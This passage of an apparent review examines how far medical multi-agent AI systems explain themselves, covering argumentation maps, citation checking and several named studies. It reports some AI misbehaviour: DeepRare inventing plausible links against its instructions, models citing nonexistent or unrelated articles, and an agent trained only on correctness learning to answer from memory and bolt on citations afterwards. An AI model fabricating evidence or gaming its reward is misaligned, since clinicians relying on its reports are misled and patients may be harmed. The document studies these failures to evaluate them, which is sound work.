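Nori and colleagues published a full transcript of one exchange between the panel and the gatekeeper, which shows how much information a reader gets. The patient is a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling, and scans show thickened tissue around her heart, her large blood vessels and the area behind her abdomen. The panel asks 15 questions in three rounds, then ranks three possible diagnoses: IgG4-related disease (an immune condition that can form masses in many organs), Erdheim-Chester disease (a rare disorder in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in tissue) and lymphoma.

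Each role that speaks gets a line or two in the record. The panel names the blood level of the antibody IgG4 as the decisive test and writes that a marked rise would strongly support its first diagnosis, IgG4-related disease. Dr. Challenger remarks that bone involvement could point to Erdheim-Chester disease instead, but that the blood test is quicker and cheaper. Dr. Stewardship approves. The level comes back normal, and IgG4-related disease drops from first place to third. The panel then orders a biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a genetic test. The results all fit Erdheim-Chester disease, the correct diagnosis.

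The order of these events is the most valuable part of the transcript because it shows that the panel stated what would count as evidence before it saw the result, so it can't have invented that criterion to fit the outcome. A summary written at the end couldn't give this assurance, since it could make any path look orderly. A reader can also see which tests the panel ordered and confirm Dr. Stewardship's claim that none was a duplicate.

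An accurate record of the exchange can still contain false information about the patient. The published case did not include an IgG4 level, biopsy results or X-rays, so the gatekeeper made them up, while the genetic result was real. The gatekeeper has access to the final diagnosis and is instructed to invent findings consistent with the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, real and invented, and found none that gave the diagnosis away. The transcript marks the invented results for readers, but the panel could not tell which ones were invented. In a hospital, agents can likewise accurately repeat false information from a mislabelled sample or an outdated medication list.

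The role names also suggest more independent review than takes place. One model plays the whole panel, so when Dr. Stewardship approves a test, the model is approving its own choice. The label on a line shows only which role's instruction the model was following. Dr. Checklist, by design, never appears in the record.

The reasons for the panel's choices are even harder to recover. Only two of its seven messages include any discussion. The panel doesn't say why it asks its 15 questions, and it doesn't justify its final diagnosis, even after a prompt asks whether it is sure. It is supposed to commit only when its certainty passes a threshold, but the transcript gives neither the certainty nor the threshold. Dr. Stewardship calls the biopsy essential under an unexplained "tissue-proof rule."

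Even the clearest step can be interpreted in more than one way. The normal IgG4 level arrived in the same message as two other sets of blood results, including raised markers of inflammation, and the panel did not record which results changed its ranking. Earlier, the panel had asked about diabetes insipidus, a hormonal disorder that causes heavy urination, and was told that the woman had it. Diabetes insipidus is a well-known feature of Erdheim-Chester disease, so a specialist would expect it to count in favour of that diagnosis, but the panel never mentioned it again. The answer may have helped to put the disease on the list, or the model may have ignored it. To find out, someone would have to rerun the case with a different answer to that one question and see whether the list changed.

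## Can a formal map of arguments show why one treatment was chosen?

MAI-DxO's transcript shows the order of events, but not which finding moved IgG4-related disease from first place to third. ArgMed-Agents, one of the nine systems in the Mayo Clinic review, is meant to leave readers less to guess. Its agents turn their discussion into a map of which arguments attack which, and a conventional program uses the map to determine which treatments remain. Anyone who has the map can repeat that last step and should get the same result.

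### From a conversation to a map

Hong and colleagues give the generator a set of argument schemes, templates for common kinds of reasoning in clinical discussions. The scheme for choosing a treatment has three premises: the patient has facts *F*, the aim is to achieve goal *G*, and decision *D* promotes *G*. The conclusion is that doctors should consider *D*. For the 24-year-old woman with palpitations, *F* would include her fast rhythm and asthma, *G* would be a normal rhythm, and *D* might be adenosine. Other schemes cover side effects and dangers.

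The verifier goes through the critical questions that come with each scheme, such as whether any evidence shows that *D* promotes *G*, and produces the answers itself. For every objection, the generator produces a new argument, which goes on the map as an attack on the old one.

The finished map contains arguments for decisions, such as "give verapamil", and arguments for beliefs, such as "adenosine can close this patient's airways". Any two decisions attack each other, because the patient should get only one of the drugs. Beliefs can attack decisions, but not the reverse, which makes sense because wanting to give adenosine is not evidence against asthma.

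### Which arguments survive

The method for picking the survivors goes back to Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. An abstract argumentation framework is a pair (𝒜, ℛ), where 𝒜 is a set of arguments and ℛ lists which of them attack which. It is abstract because the theory ignores the content of the arguments and looks only at the attacks. The definitions build on one another:

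- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks any member.
- A set *S* defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of *S* attacks the attacker.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A preferred set is an admissible set that nobody can enlarge without making it inadmissible.
- The grounded set is the cautious choice. Write Γ(*S*) for all the arguments that *S* defends, start from the empty set *E*₀ = ∅, and compute *E*ₖ₊₁ = Γ(*E*ₖ) until nothing changes.

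In practice, the grounded set starts with the arguments that nothing attacks. It then takes in whatever those arguments defend, and so on.

In the asthma case, argument A is "give adenosine", B is "her asthma makes adenosine unsafe", and C is "give verapamil". A and C attack each other, and B attacks A. Nothing attacks B, so B is the first to enter the grounded set, which holds the accepted arguments. B defends C by attacking A, C's only attacker, so C enters too. The grounded set is {B, C}, and the map supports verapamil.

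The table shows what happens when the agents leave out B or invent arguments. D is the false claim "she has no asthma", which attacks B. E is the false claim "she has heart failure", which attacks C.

| Arguments in the map | Grounded set | Preferred sets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | {B, C} | {B, C} | Verapamil |
| A, C | Empty | {A} and {C} | Open |
| A, B, C, D | {D} | {A, D} and {C, D} | Open |
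| A, B, C, D, E | {A, D, E} | {A, D, E} | Adenosine |

Without B, the choice between the two drugs is deadlocked. Dung illustrates this kind of deadlock with one argument that Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and another that he was not because he was a Republican. A cautious reasoner accepts neither. Adding D has much the same effect, because it defeats the only reason for preferring verapamil. In these two rows, the physician can at least see that the matter is unsettled. In the last row, two false statements produce a single definite recommendation for the drug that could close the patient's airways.

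The solver's calculation is correct in all four rows, and a physician could check it by hand. But the arguments and the attacks come from a language model, and the solver cannot check whether an argument is true. One more argument, such as "her record lists asthma", would defeat D and restore B. Whether that argument appears depends on the verifier, which in ArgMed-Agents is the same model as the generator. Invented facts are a known problem in agent discussions, and *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) includes a check for them.

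The map does make it easy to find which attack mattered. *ARGORA* (2026), a general system in which several simulated experts argue, removes one link at a time and recalculates the decision. On the asthma map, removing B's attack on A reopens the choice, while removing C's attack on A changes nothing because B already defeats adenosine. This shows exactly why the solver chose as it did, which a transcript can't do, but it doesn't explain why the language model wrote B.

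### Two drugs left standing

Hong and colleagues use an example from a US medical licensing question, in which an 18-year-old woman with recurrent migraines and essential tremor, a shaking of unknown cause, needs a drug to prevent the headaches. The agents propose valproic acid, propranolol and verapamil. Two further arguments attack valproic acid, one because the drug can damage the liver and cause birth defects, the other because it could worsen her tremor.

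The solver rejects valproic acid and keeps two explanation sets, which correspond to Dung's preferred sets. Both contain the two objections to valproic acid, but one includes propranolol and the other verapamil. The map therefore explains well why the patient should not take valproic acid, but not which of the other two drugs she should take. The paper doesn't explain how the system gets from the two remaining drugs to one exam answer.

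Propranolol also treats essential tremor, which is presumably why the examiners included a tremor in her case. But a framework made only of attacks between arguments has no direct way to count a point in a drug's favour. Someone would have to recast the point as an objection to verapamil, for instance that verapamil leaves the tremor untreated.

When several sets of arguments remain, comparing them can still show how much they differ. *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation* (2026) describes an urgent decision between treatment X, treatment Y and waiting for more data. The justifications for X and Y have no argument in common, but each shares one with the case for waiting. In the migraine example, the two justifications differ only in the drug, so the disagreement is much narrower.

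### What is proved and what is conjectured

Dung proved that every framework has exactly one grounded set and at least one preferred set, and that every preferred set contains the grounded one. These guarantees hold for ArgMed-Agents as long as its solver follows Dung's definitions. Hong and colleagues' written definition is looser, because it accepts an argument if something attacks just one of its attackers, whereas Dung requires a counterattack on every attacker. Read literally, their definition would accept adenosine for the woman with asthma, because adenosine attacks one of its attackers, verapamil, even though nothing answers the objection about her airways. The migraine result follows Dung's stricter rule, so the error may be only in the text.

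Hong and colleagues conjecture that the clinical reasoning contains an error if and only if no treatment survives, but they prove nothing about the system itself. If they are right, a blank result would reliably indicate an error, and any recommendation would be free of reasoning errors.

Hong and colleagues' data count against the conjecture. They found identifiable errors in only 63% of the cases in which no treatment survived. They trace about three quarters of the errors to conflicting knowledge in the model and the rest to gaps in its knowledge. The converse also seems doubtful. With GPT-4 the system got about 17% of the licensing questions wrong, and the conjecture holds only if no treatment survived in any of those cases. They don't report whether that was so.

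A blank result can also come from sound reasoning. If the woman with palpitations really did have heart failure as well as asthma, B would rule out adenosine and E would rule out verapamil, leaving neither drug. A blank result shows only that the agents found an unanswered objection to every treatment they thought of, which is still useful for a physician to know.

### Accuracy, and a test without readers

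Hong and colleagues tested the system on 300 randomly chosen questions from each of two datasets, MedQA and PubMedQA, after removing general-knowledge questions. MedQA has multiple-choice questions from medical licensing examinations. PubMedQA has yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts, such as whether taking statins before heart bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation afterwards. They compared the system with direct answering and with chain of thought, in which the model writes out its steps before answering.

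| Model | Method | MedQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Direct answer | 52.7% | 68.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Chain of thought | 48.0% | 71.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | ArgMed-Agents | 62.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4 | Direct answer | 67.8% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4 | Chain of thought | 71.4% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4 | ArgMed-Agents | 83.3% | 81.6% |

With 300 questions, a score near 80% has a margin of error of between four and five percentage points. With GPT-4, ArgMed-Agents' 4.4-point lead over chain of thought on PubMedQA could therefore be due to chance, while its lead of nearly 12 points on MedQA is harder to attribute to chance. The cause of the MedQA lead is unclear. ArgMed-Agents uses up to eight turns per question, and the study didn't test the other methods with as much computation or test the dialogue without the solver. Some MedQA questions are also flawed. Physicians who reviewed samples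 for *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, found items that can't be answered because an electrocardiogram or photograph is missing.

Newer models may also gain less from formal argument. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) tested several such methods with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on non-medical tasks. Across six sets of debates, ArgLLM, an established method, was right about 65% of the time, compared with 74% for the model's direct answers. Han and colleagues' own method for debates reached 78%, just ahead of the best direct competitor at 77%. On this evidence, people's ability to inspect the map is a better reason for mapping arguments than improved accuracy.

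No clinician or patient rated the explanations in Hong and colleagues' study, although the paper's abstract says that the explanations increase users' confidence. Instead, a language model trained for the purpose read the records of 100 MedQA questions and guessed which answer the system had chosen. With GPT-4, it guessed correctly for 91% of ArgMed-Agents' records, compared with 73% for chain of thought and 68% for direct answers. The team's older system, which reasons from guidelines in computer-readable form, scored 95%. High scores show that the records lead clearly to the answers, but a record full of false arguments could score just as well if it led just as clearly to the wrong drug.

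### Weighing arguments instead of counting survivors

Before language models, developers could keep invented arguments out by taking the rules from guidelines. *ROAD2H*, from 2023, does this for patients with several conditions. For example, a beta blocker and a common type of reliever inhaler for asthma work against each other, so if the system accepts the beta blocker, it chooses a different inhaler.

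*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) applied a method called ArgEval to glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads four clinical guidelines, lists the treatments, and builds a tree of arguments for and against each one. Every argument has a condition. For example, one objection to surgery applies only if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or if the patient scores below 50 on a 100-point scale of everyday functioning. For a new patient, the model extracts the relevant facts, and a program removes the arguments whose conditions are not met.

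The arguments also have strengths between 0 and 1, estimated by the model. If the attackers of a treatment have strengths *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ, their combined strength is

*v*ₐ = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)⋯(1 − *v*ₙ)

and the supporters combine in the same way into *v*ₛ. A treatment with starting score τ ends up with

σ = τ − τ(*v*ₐ − *v*ₛ) if the attackers are at least as strong, or
σ = τ + (1 − τ)(*v*ₛ − *v*ₐ) if the supporters are stronger.

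This solves the migraine problem, because the tremor can now count in propranolol's favour. But it creates another problem, because enough supporting arguments can now outweigh a contraindication, whereas in Dung's framework one unanswered objection rules a treatment out. Suppose adenosine starts at 0.5, the asthma objection has strength 0.9, and the argument that adenosine usually stops this rhythm has strength 0.8. Adenosine then scores 0.45. A second argument in its favour, that it wears off in seconds, has strength 0.6. Including it raises the supporters' combined strength to 0.92 and adenosine's score to 0.51, just above the midpoint.

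Similarly, for one patient in the glioblastoma study, four arguments for a high dose of radiation outweighed two correct arguments that a lower dose suits elderly people better. The system also failed to account for the tumour's position in the thalamus, deep inside the brain, which ruled out surgery. Dejl and colleagues adjusted the strengths of the arguments and clarified two descriptions that the model uses to extract patient facts. Because the system uses the same argument trees for every patient, these corrections raised agreement with the reference labels across the whole dataset from 80.1% to 87.8%. ArgMed-Agents builds a new map for each question, so correcting one map would not correct the others.

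The gain probably overstates what one correction would do in a hospital. The dataset's 360 patients are invented and cover every combination of a few ages, tumour positions and other features, so a third have a tumour in the thalamus. The labels come from rules that an oncologist informed and reviewed, not from the treatment or survival of real patients. The scoring is also lenient. Taken literally, it counts a score of exactly 0.5 as correct whether the label is "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended". In most of the better versions, a treatment also scores 0.5 when no argument applies to the patient.

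Dejl and colleagues tried 16 versions of ArgEval, eight on each of two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. Agreement ranged from 44% to 88%, and only two versions beat the same model answering directly. Because the trees are reusable, even the version that generated the most text produced less than half as much as direct answers. But reuse also means that a mistake in an argument's strength, like a correction, affects every patient to whom the argument applies.

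### Looking inside the arguments

Dung's theory treats each argument as a single point on the map, so a physician who doubts B can't see which part of it to check. Several recent medical systems divide arguments into parts. The agents in *MedLA* split each argument into a general rule, a fact about the patient and a conclusion, then compare their reasoning premise by premise. For B, the rule is that adenosine is unsafe in asthma and the fact is that the patient has asthma. The false argument D attacks only that fact, which the physician can check in the patient's record.

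*From Answers to Arguments* (2026) uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme, which divides an argument into data, a claim, a warrant that connects them, and backing for the warrant. It penalises fabricated claims when it scores the backing. In *MedCollab* (Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a specialist agent must leave the discussion unless it can point to evidence in the patient's case for at least one condition in its field. The remaining agents link their arguments to that evidence and to research papers.

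*Dialectic-Med* (2026) extends attacks to medical images. An opponent agent looks for visual evidence against a diagnosis, and its attack counts only if the attack's strength passes a threshold. Strength is the model's average attention to the parts of the image that the opponent cites. A radiologist can inspect those parts, but high attention within the model doesn't make the objection medically sound.

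### What people make of the arguments

Clinicians did try out one later system, from the same Chinese university as ArgMed-Agents. *An intention-oriented multi-agent dialogue system for patient-centered decision-making* (Liu and Xiao, 2026) describes the system, which was built to answer questions about Graves' eye disease, a complication of thyroid disease. Its three agents are conventional programs, not language models. They take evidence from recent papers and give each item a value, from +8 for evidence that confirms a treatment to −8 for a contraindication. If the program adds these values up, as the description suggests, two items of moderate support at +4 each would cancel a contraindication.

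Fifteen physicians tried the system and gave a thumbs-down to fewer than 5% of its answers, though Liu and Xiao concede that users tend to complain only about serious errors. The physicians also gave it 9.6 out of 10 for overall satisfaction, compared with 9.3 for online services staffed by doctors. No patients took part, although these scores are meant to measure patients' experience.

*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) proposes that people take a more active role by adding their own reasons and limits, which the agent then uses to redraw the map. A physician could then supply the missing B, but would first have to notice that it was missing, and people don't naturally insist on a complete set of arguments. In *Empirically Testing Explanation Preferences in Computational Argumentation*, Scheffers, Bex and Brinkhuis (2026) showed 301 people everyday scenarios with a claim, some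 objections and some possible replies, and asked them to explain the claim by choosing replies. With two objections, 51% of the explanations answered both without including anything irrelevant. With three objections, only 18% answered them all.

Most participants chose a single reply. They were not clinicians judging treatments, but their choices suggest that people often find a shorter explanation more natural than the one that formally justifies the decision. A one-line case for verapamil might satisfy a busy physician but leave the question of heart failure unanswered.

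## Do cited sources let a clinician check a conclusion?

A map of arguments can show that the asthma objection ruled out adenosine, but not that the objection is true. To check that, a physician has to consult a source outside the map, such as a guideline, a study or the patient's record. Eight of the nine systems in the Mayo Clinic review supply retrieved evidence that a physician could use for this check, but whether it helps depends on what the physician finds after following the link.

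### Four questions about a citation

A citation can pass or fail on four separate points:

- **Existence:** is there such a source?
- **Relevance:** is the source about the matter in question?
- **Support:** does the source back up the particular claim attached to it?
- **Influence:** did the source affect the system's answer?

Suppose the five-agent team's report on the woman with palpitations has ten citations. One is to an article that doesn't exist. Two are to real articles on other subjects, one about verapamil for cluster headaches and the other about inhalers in pregnancy. Two more are relevant but don't support the sentences that cite them. The report says "never" about adenosine where the cited guideline advises caution, and its verapamil dose differs from the one used in the cited trial. The other five support their claims, but the log shows that the retrieval agent fetched three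 of them after the specialist agent had already settled on verapamil, so at most two could have affected the choice.

| Question | What it takes to answer | Citations left (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Looking up the source | 9 of 10 |
| Relevance | Reading the title and abstract | 7 of 10 |
| Support | Comparing the passage with the claim | 5 of 10 |
| Influence | Knowing what the system had read when it chose, and testing whether it mattered | At most 2 of 10 |

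The developers could truthfully advertise that 90% of the citations are real. A physician with enough time could check the first three rows, but would need access to the system to check the last one.

The counts fall from one question to the next only because the example drops each citation at its first failure. In practice, a source can influence an answer without supporting it. The specialist might have leaned towards verapamil simply because the article on cluster headaches mentioned it. The four questions also don't cover missing sources, such as a warning that the retrieval agent never found.

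### How DeepRare collects its sources

One of the largest tests of a system that cites its sources concerns rare diseases, where patients often wait more than five years for a diagnosis and most doctors have little experience to draw on. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, describe DeepRare, which *Nature* published in February 2026. Its central host is a language model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, with a memory that stores what the other agents find. Six specialised agents run more than 40 tools between them. A case goes through five steps:

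1. One agent translates the doctor's notes into terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of more than 18,000 signs and symptoms.
2. Search agents look for articles and web pages about those symptoms, and for similar patients in a bank of 67,795 past cases. Older diagnostic programs suggest diseases of their own.
3. The host drafts a list of possible diseases. If the patient has had genetic testing, a program called Exomiser ranks the gene variants, and the host revises its list.
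4. The system searches again, this time using the names of the diseases on the list, and the host judges whether each diagnosis holds up. If it rejects them all, the process starts again with a wider search.
5. The host ranks the five most likely diseases and writes a few sentences of reasoning for each, with numbered references and links.

A source retrieved in the fourth step can lead the host to drop a disease, but it can't have suggested that disease, because the system found the source by searching for the disease's name. The finished report doesn't separate these sources from the ones retrieved earlier.

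The host also doesn't read most of the pages it cites. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini by default, condenses each page to a paragraph, which the host uses instead. If that paragraph leaves out an exception, a clinician who follows the link will read more complete evidence than the host did. The host's final instructions also encourage it to cite many sources and forbid it to label any reference as coming from its own review of the diagnoses, although that review helped decide the list.

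### How often DeepRare is right

Zhao and colleagues tested DeepRare on 6,401 cases from eight datasets and 162 from a ninth. From symptoms alone, it ranked the correct disease first 57.18% of the time on average, compared with 33.39% for the next best method, the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have long since replaced both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

That average gives equal weight to each of the seven public datasets, although the smallest has 40 patients and the largest 2,283. If every patient counts equally, DeepRare's score falls to about 44%, and its lead over Claude shrinks from 24 percentage points to about 15. DeepRare scored 73% on a collection of metabolic diseases but only 29% on records from a Boston hospital, which are probably closer to what a doctor would enter.

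Genetic data helped DeepRare considerably. Zhao and colleagues added exome data, which covers the protein-coding parts of the genome, for 168 patients at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai. DeepRare then ranked the correct disease first in 69.1% of cases, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser alone, a difference of about 22 patients. DeepRare uses Exomiser as one of its tools, so the difference is what the rest of the system adds. The gap was smaller at a second hospital, in Hunan, where DeepRare scored 63.6% and Exomiser 58.0%.

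Zhao and colleagues also switched off parts of the system, with GPT-4o as the host, which gives some evidence about influence:

| Version | Metabolic diseases (624 cases) | Cases from published papers (370 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 35% | 31% |
| With similar patients | 70% | 41% |
| With other tools and self-review | 37% | 39% |
| Full DeepRare | 73% | 52% |

On the metabolic diseases, the similar patients account for nearly all of the improvement. The literature searches, diagnostic programs and self-review together add two or three points. So if a report on one of these patients cites six articles and one similar case, the similar case probably influenced the diagnosis most, but a doctor couldn't tell that from the reference list. On the cases from published papers, the similar patients and the other tools helped about equally. These are averages, so they can't show which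 source affected a particular patient's diagnosis.

### What the 95.4% measures

Ten specialists in rare diseases reviewed 180 cases diagnosed by DeepRare, with three to each case. They saw the patient's details, the system's diagnoses and the list of references, and they marked a reference as accurate if it was reliable and directly relevant to the system's final diagnosis. On average, 95.4% of the references in a case were accurate. In at least half of the cases, every reference was accurate.

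The figure therefore shows whether the cited sources exist and are relevant, but not whether they influenced the system's conclusion. It also doesn't show whether a source supports the sentence that cites it, because a page can be reliable and relevant to a disease without backing up that sentence.

The abstract of *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (*Nature*, 2026) reports "95.4% agreement on its reasoning chains", which makes it sound as if the specialists had endorsed the system's logic. A RARE Daily news report, *AI System Has Potential to Shorten Rare Disease Diagnostic Odyssey* (2026), more accurately describes the figure as the share of cited evidence that was reliable and relevant.

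The specialists found two main kinds of bad reference. When DeepRare had no real address for a source, it sometimes made up a plausible link, even though its instructions forbid this. Other references were sources it had fetched for a wrong diagnosis, so they were unrelated to the patient's true disease.

A program checks the links before the user sees them, but it confirms only that each address has the right format and that a server responds. This can catch a dead link, but the program counts a redirect as a success, so an invented address that redirects to a journal's home page would pass.

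The specialists must have accepted many of the sources cited for wrong diagnoses. Zhao and colleagues drew the 180 cases at random, and on average across the public datasets, the correct disease is missing from DeepRare's top five about a third of the time. If the specialists had rejected every source for a wrong disease, many cases would have scored zero, but the published scores run from about 65% to 100%. Unless the sample was unusually easy, many reports in which all five diagnoses were wrong got high marks for their references.

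If DeepRare wrongly diagnoses Cornelia de Lange syndrome, specialists can correctly judge a good review article on the syndrome to be reliable and relevant to that diagnosis, but the article doesn't help the patient, who has something else.

A separate review of DeepRare's failures points the same way. Three specialists classified 200 cases in which the correct disease was not in the top five:

| What went wrong | Cases |
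|---|---|
| Gave the wrong weight to the patient's signs and symptoms | 82 |
| Chose a different disease that looks much the same | 77 |
| Chose a related disease | 31 |
| Got a fact wrong in its reasoning | 5 |
| Misused the retrieved evidence | 5 |

In one kind of weighting error, DeepRare gives too much weight to a positive test for antinuclear antibodies, which is common in many conditions, and too little to a very low level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, which is far more specific. A doctor could check every source in such a report and find them all real, relevant and correctly quoted, because the error lies in how the host weighed one finding against another. Only about 5% of the failures involved the kind of mistake that checking citations is good at catching.

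### When the evidence is a score, a path or a log

DrugAgent and BRAD, two of the research systems in the Mayo Clinic review, cite things other than documents, and the four questions don't fit those citations as well.

DrugAgent's reasoning agent predicts whether a drug acts on a protein by weighing a machine-learning model's score, a path through a network of biomedical facts, and passages from the literature.

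A scientist can read and check the passages as usual. The path needs more care. Suppose it links a drug to protein A, which the drug blocks, and then links protein A to protein B, which binds to it. Both links may have excellent sources, but it doesn't follow that the drug acts on B. The score is the hardest of the three to check because there is nothing to read. A scientist can confirm that the model produced the number but can't tell why.

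DrugAgent's developers report that its F1 is 45% higher than the baseline's, a relative gain from 0.355 to 0.514, or about 16 points, on a set of drugs that inhibit enzymes called kinases. The baseline was a multi-agent version on GPT-4o mini without the step-by-step reasoning, so the figure doesn't show that DrugAgent beats the best conventional prediction software. An F1 of 0.514 is still modest, because if precision and recall were equal, nearly half of the interactions it predicted would be false. When the developers removed the agents in turn, losing the machine-learning model reduced performance most, and losing the search agent, whose evidence is the easiest for a scientist to read, reduced it least.

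BRAD, the single agent that looks for biomarkers, logs its use of tools. A biologist can see which database it searched and what came back, and can repeat the search. The log is good evidence that the search took place, which an agent's own account can't guarantee. The biologist still has to compare BRAD's summary with the results, and can't tell from the log which result changed the conclusion.

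### Real papers about the wrong disease

A language model without a search tool has to cite from memory. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with five models and 36 clinical scenarios. Each scenario involves a pair of nerve or muscle diseases that doctors can easily confuse, such as Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy. The researchers then looked up every PubMed identifier the models gave, which is the number PubMed assigns to each article.

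When nobody asked for citations, the four models tested this way produced no relevant identifiers at all. When the researchers told three models to cite an article for every claim, the models complied, with poor results:

| Model | Identifiers | Relevant | Unrelated field | No such article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 88 (15%) | 455 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 49 (12%) | 331 | 35 |
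| DeepSeek-V3 | 163 | 17 (10%) | 135 | 11 |

About 94% of Claude Opus 4.6's identifiers lead to a real article, but only 15% lead to one in the right field. Ahmed and colleagues argue that a real but irrelevant citation is worse than none, because a clinician who checks quickly will find a genuine paper and may not notice that it concerns another disease. They judged relevance only by whether the article's title contained neuromuscular terms, which probably excludes some useful papers but can hardly explain a gap this large.

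Other language models are poor at catching fake or irrelevant citations. Ahmed and colleagues asked three of them to rate how verifiable answers were on a five-point scale. Without a report on which cited identifiers were real and relevant, the models rated how well referenced the text looked. They gave 4.34 to answers written from memory and 4.59 to answers from the researchers' own system, which cites real and relevant articles. With the report, the score for answers from memory fell to 1.38, while the score for the researchers' system barely changed.

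### Attaching a source to every fact

Ahmed and colleagues' own system, HEG-TKG, tries to prevent bad citations by attaching a source to each fact before a model writes anything. It uses a temporal knowledge graph, a network of facts that records when events happen in the course of a disease. For example, the graph might include the fact that children with Duchenne muscular dystrophy usually lose the ability to walk between the ages of 9 and 13.

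To build the graph, the researchers started with facts from curated references such as GeneReviews and Orphanet. Two language models then independently read PubMed abstracts and extracted more facts, each with a supporting quotation and the article's identifier. A program standardised the names and dates and graded the facts. Gold facts come from the curated references or match them, silver facts come from both models or two articles, and bronze facts come from one model and one article. The graph has 6,316 links between 5,481 items.

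For each scenario, a program retrieves the relevant part of the graph, and GPT-4.1 writes an answer from it. The answers cited 203 identifiers, all real and in the right field, so HEG-TKG does very well on existence and relevance. However, about 89% of the facts it retrieved were bronze, meaning that each rests on one model's reading of a single article.

In a sample of 200 claims, GPT-4.1, which had also written the claims, judged that the cited article's abstract directly supported 53%. For another 46%, the abstract was on the right topic but didn't state the claim, though the full article may support some of these. The source contradicted the remaining two claims, one of which gave a figure of 6% where the article gave 4.2%. The study's own abstract reports "99% claim-support agreement", which suggests stronger support than this because it counts every claim that the source did not contradict.

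Only 37% of the claims in HEG-TKG's answers have a citation next to them. Ahmed and colleagues still describe the answers as 100% verifiable, because the system stores every fact the model received. "Verifiable" is a generous description, since the stored facts for a typical scenario come from about 199 articles, and a neurologist who doubts an uncited sentence would have to work out which article it came from.

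Even the cited claims take too long to check. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that a typical answer from memory contains 28 clinical claims, which would take about 70 minutes to verify by hand, and that HEG-TKG cuts this time by 50% to 64%. Checking an answer would still take 25 to 35 minutes, roughly twice the length of the 15-minute consultation they have in mind. In practice a doctor would check two or three claims, so it matters a lot whether the system helps to pick the right ones. The grades might help, since a doctor could start with any treatment recommendation that has only a bronze source.

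Three neurologists who didn't know which system had written each answer rated HEG-TKG's answers as more verifiable than those GPT-4.1 gave from memory. The difference ranged from 0.67 to 1.65 points on a five-point scale. One of the three had helped to revise many of the scenarios. The smallest difference came from a first-year trainee, who marked HEG-TKG down for citing sources for things that every specialist knows. A general practitioner who has never seen the disease might want those citations.

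GPT-4.1 produced no traceable citations when Ahmed and colleagues gave it much the same sources as ordinary text, and they conclude that such citations require a graph. But they had removed the identifiers from the text, so the model had none to copy. A fairer comparison would put the identifier next to each passage. DeepRare has no such graph of its own, yet specialists mostly accept its references.

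### Training a model not to invent its evidence

Another approach changes how the model learns. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a single agent that searches guidelines, drug information and PubMed before it answers. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that earn a high reward. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, is a small, older model.

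Training first rewarded the agent only for correct answers. Its accuracy on four sets of medical exam questions rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but its explanations got worse. On a sample of 800 questions, the share of claims with no citation, or with a citation that didn't support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The agent had apparently learned to answer from memory and add references afterwards, since this earned the same reward with less work.

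They then made the reward for a correct answer conditional on the evidence. A separate model estimates the probability that a cited passage implies the claim attached to it, and a claim without a citation scores zero. If every claim scores above 0.7, the faithfulness reward *F* is the average of the scores. If even one claim falls short, *F* is −0.5. The total reward is

*R* = *A*·*G* + 0.5*F* + 0.2*V* + 0.1*C*

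where *A* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and *G* is a gate that equals 1 if *F* is positive and 0 if it isn't. *V* rewards relevant searches, and *C* is a penalty that grows with the number of searches.

The agent can't make up for one badly supported claim with three well-supported ones. Suppose it answers correctly and makes four claims, which score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. The last claim closes the gate, so the correct answer earns nothing, and the first two terms add up to −0.25. If the last claim had scored 0.8, *F* would be 0.875 and the two terms would add up to about 1.44.

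The results on the same questions were much better:

| Agent | Correct answers | Uncited or unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| MedAgent-R1 | 75.1% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o with the same search tools | 84.3% | 8.8% |

GPT-5.5 judged whether the sources supported the claims. Two physicians agreed with its judgments 91% of the time on a sample of 300 claims, so the difference between the agents is probably real. Of the studies here, this one gives the best evidence on whether cited sources support an agent's claims. The two versions trained by reinforcement learning are almost equally accurate but differ nearly sevenfold in unsupported claims, so an agent's accuracy doesn't indicate how well its sources support what it says.

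Rewarding a model for good evidence may sometimes improve its answers too. In *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a diagnostic agent with rewards for both its searches and its diagnoses. They report 13.7% higher accuracy than when they rewarded only the diagnoses. Chen and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy, perhaps because a model can answer many exam questions from memory.

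### Did the evidence change the answer?

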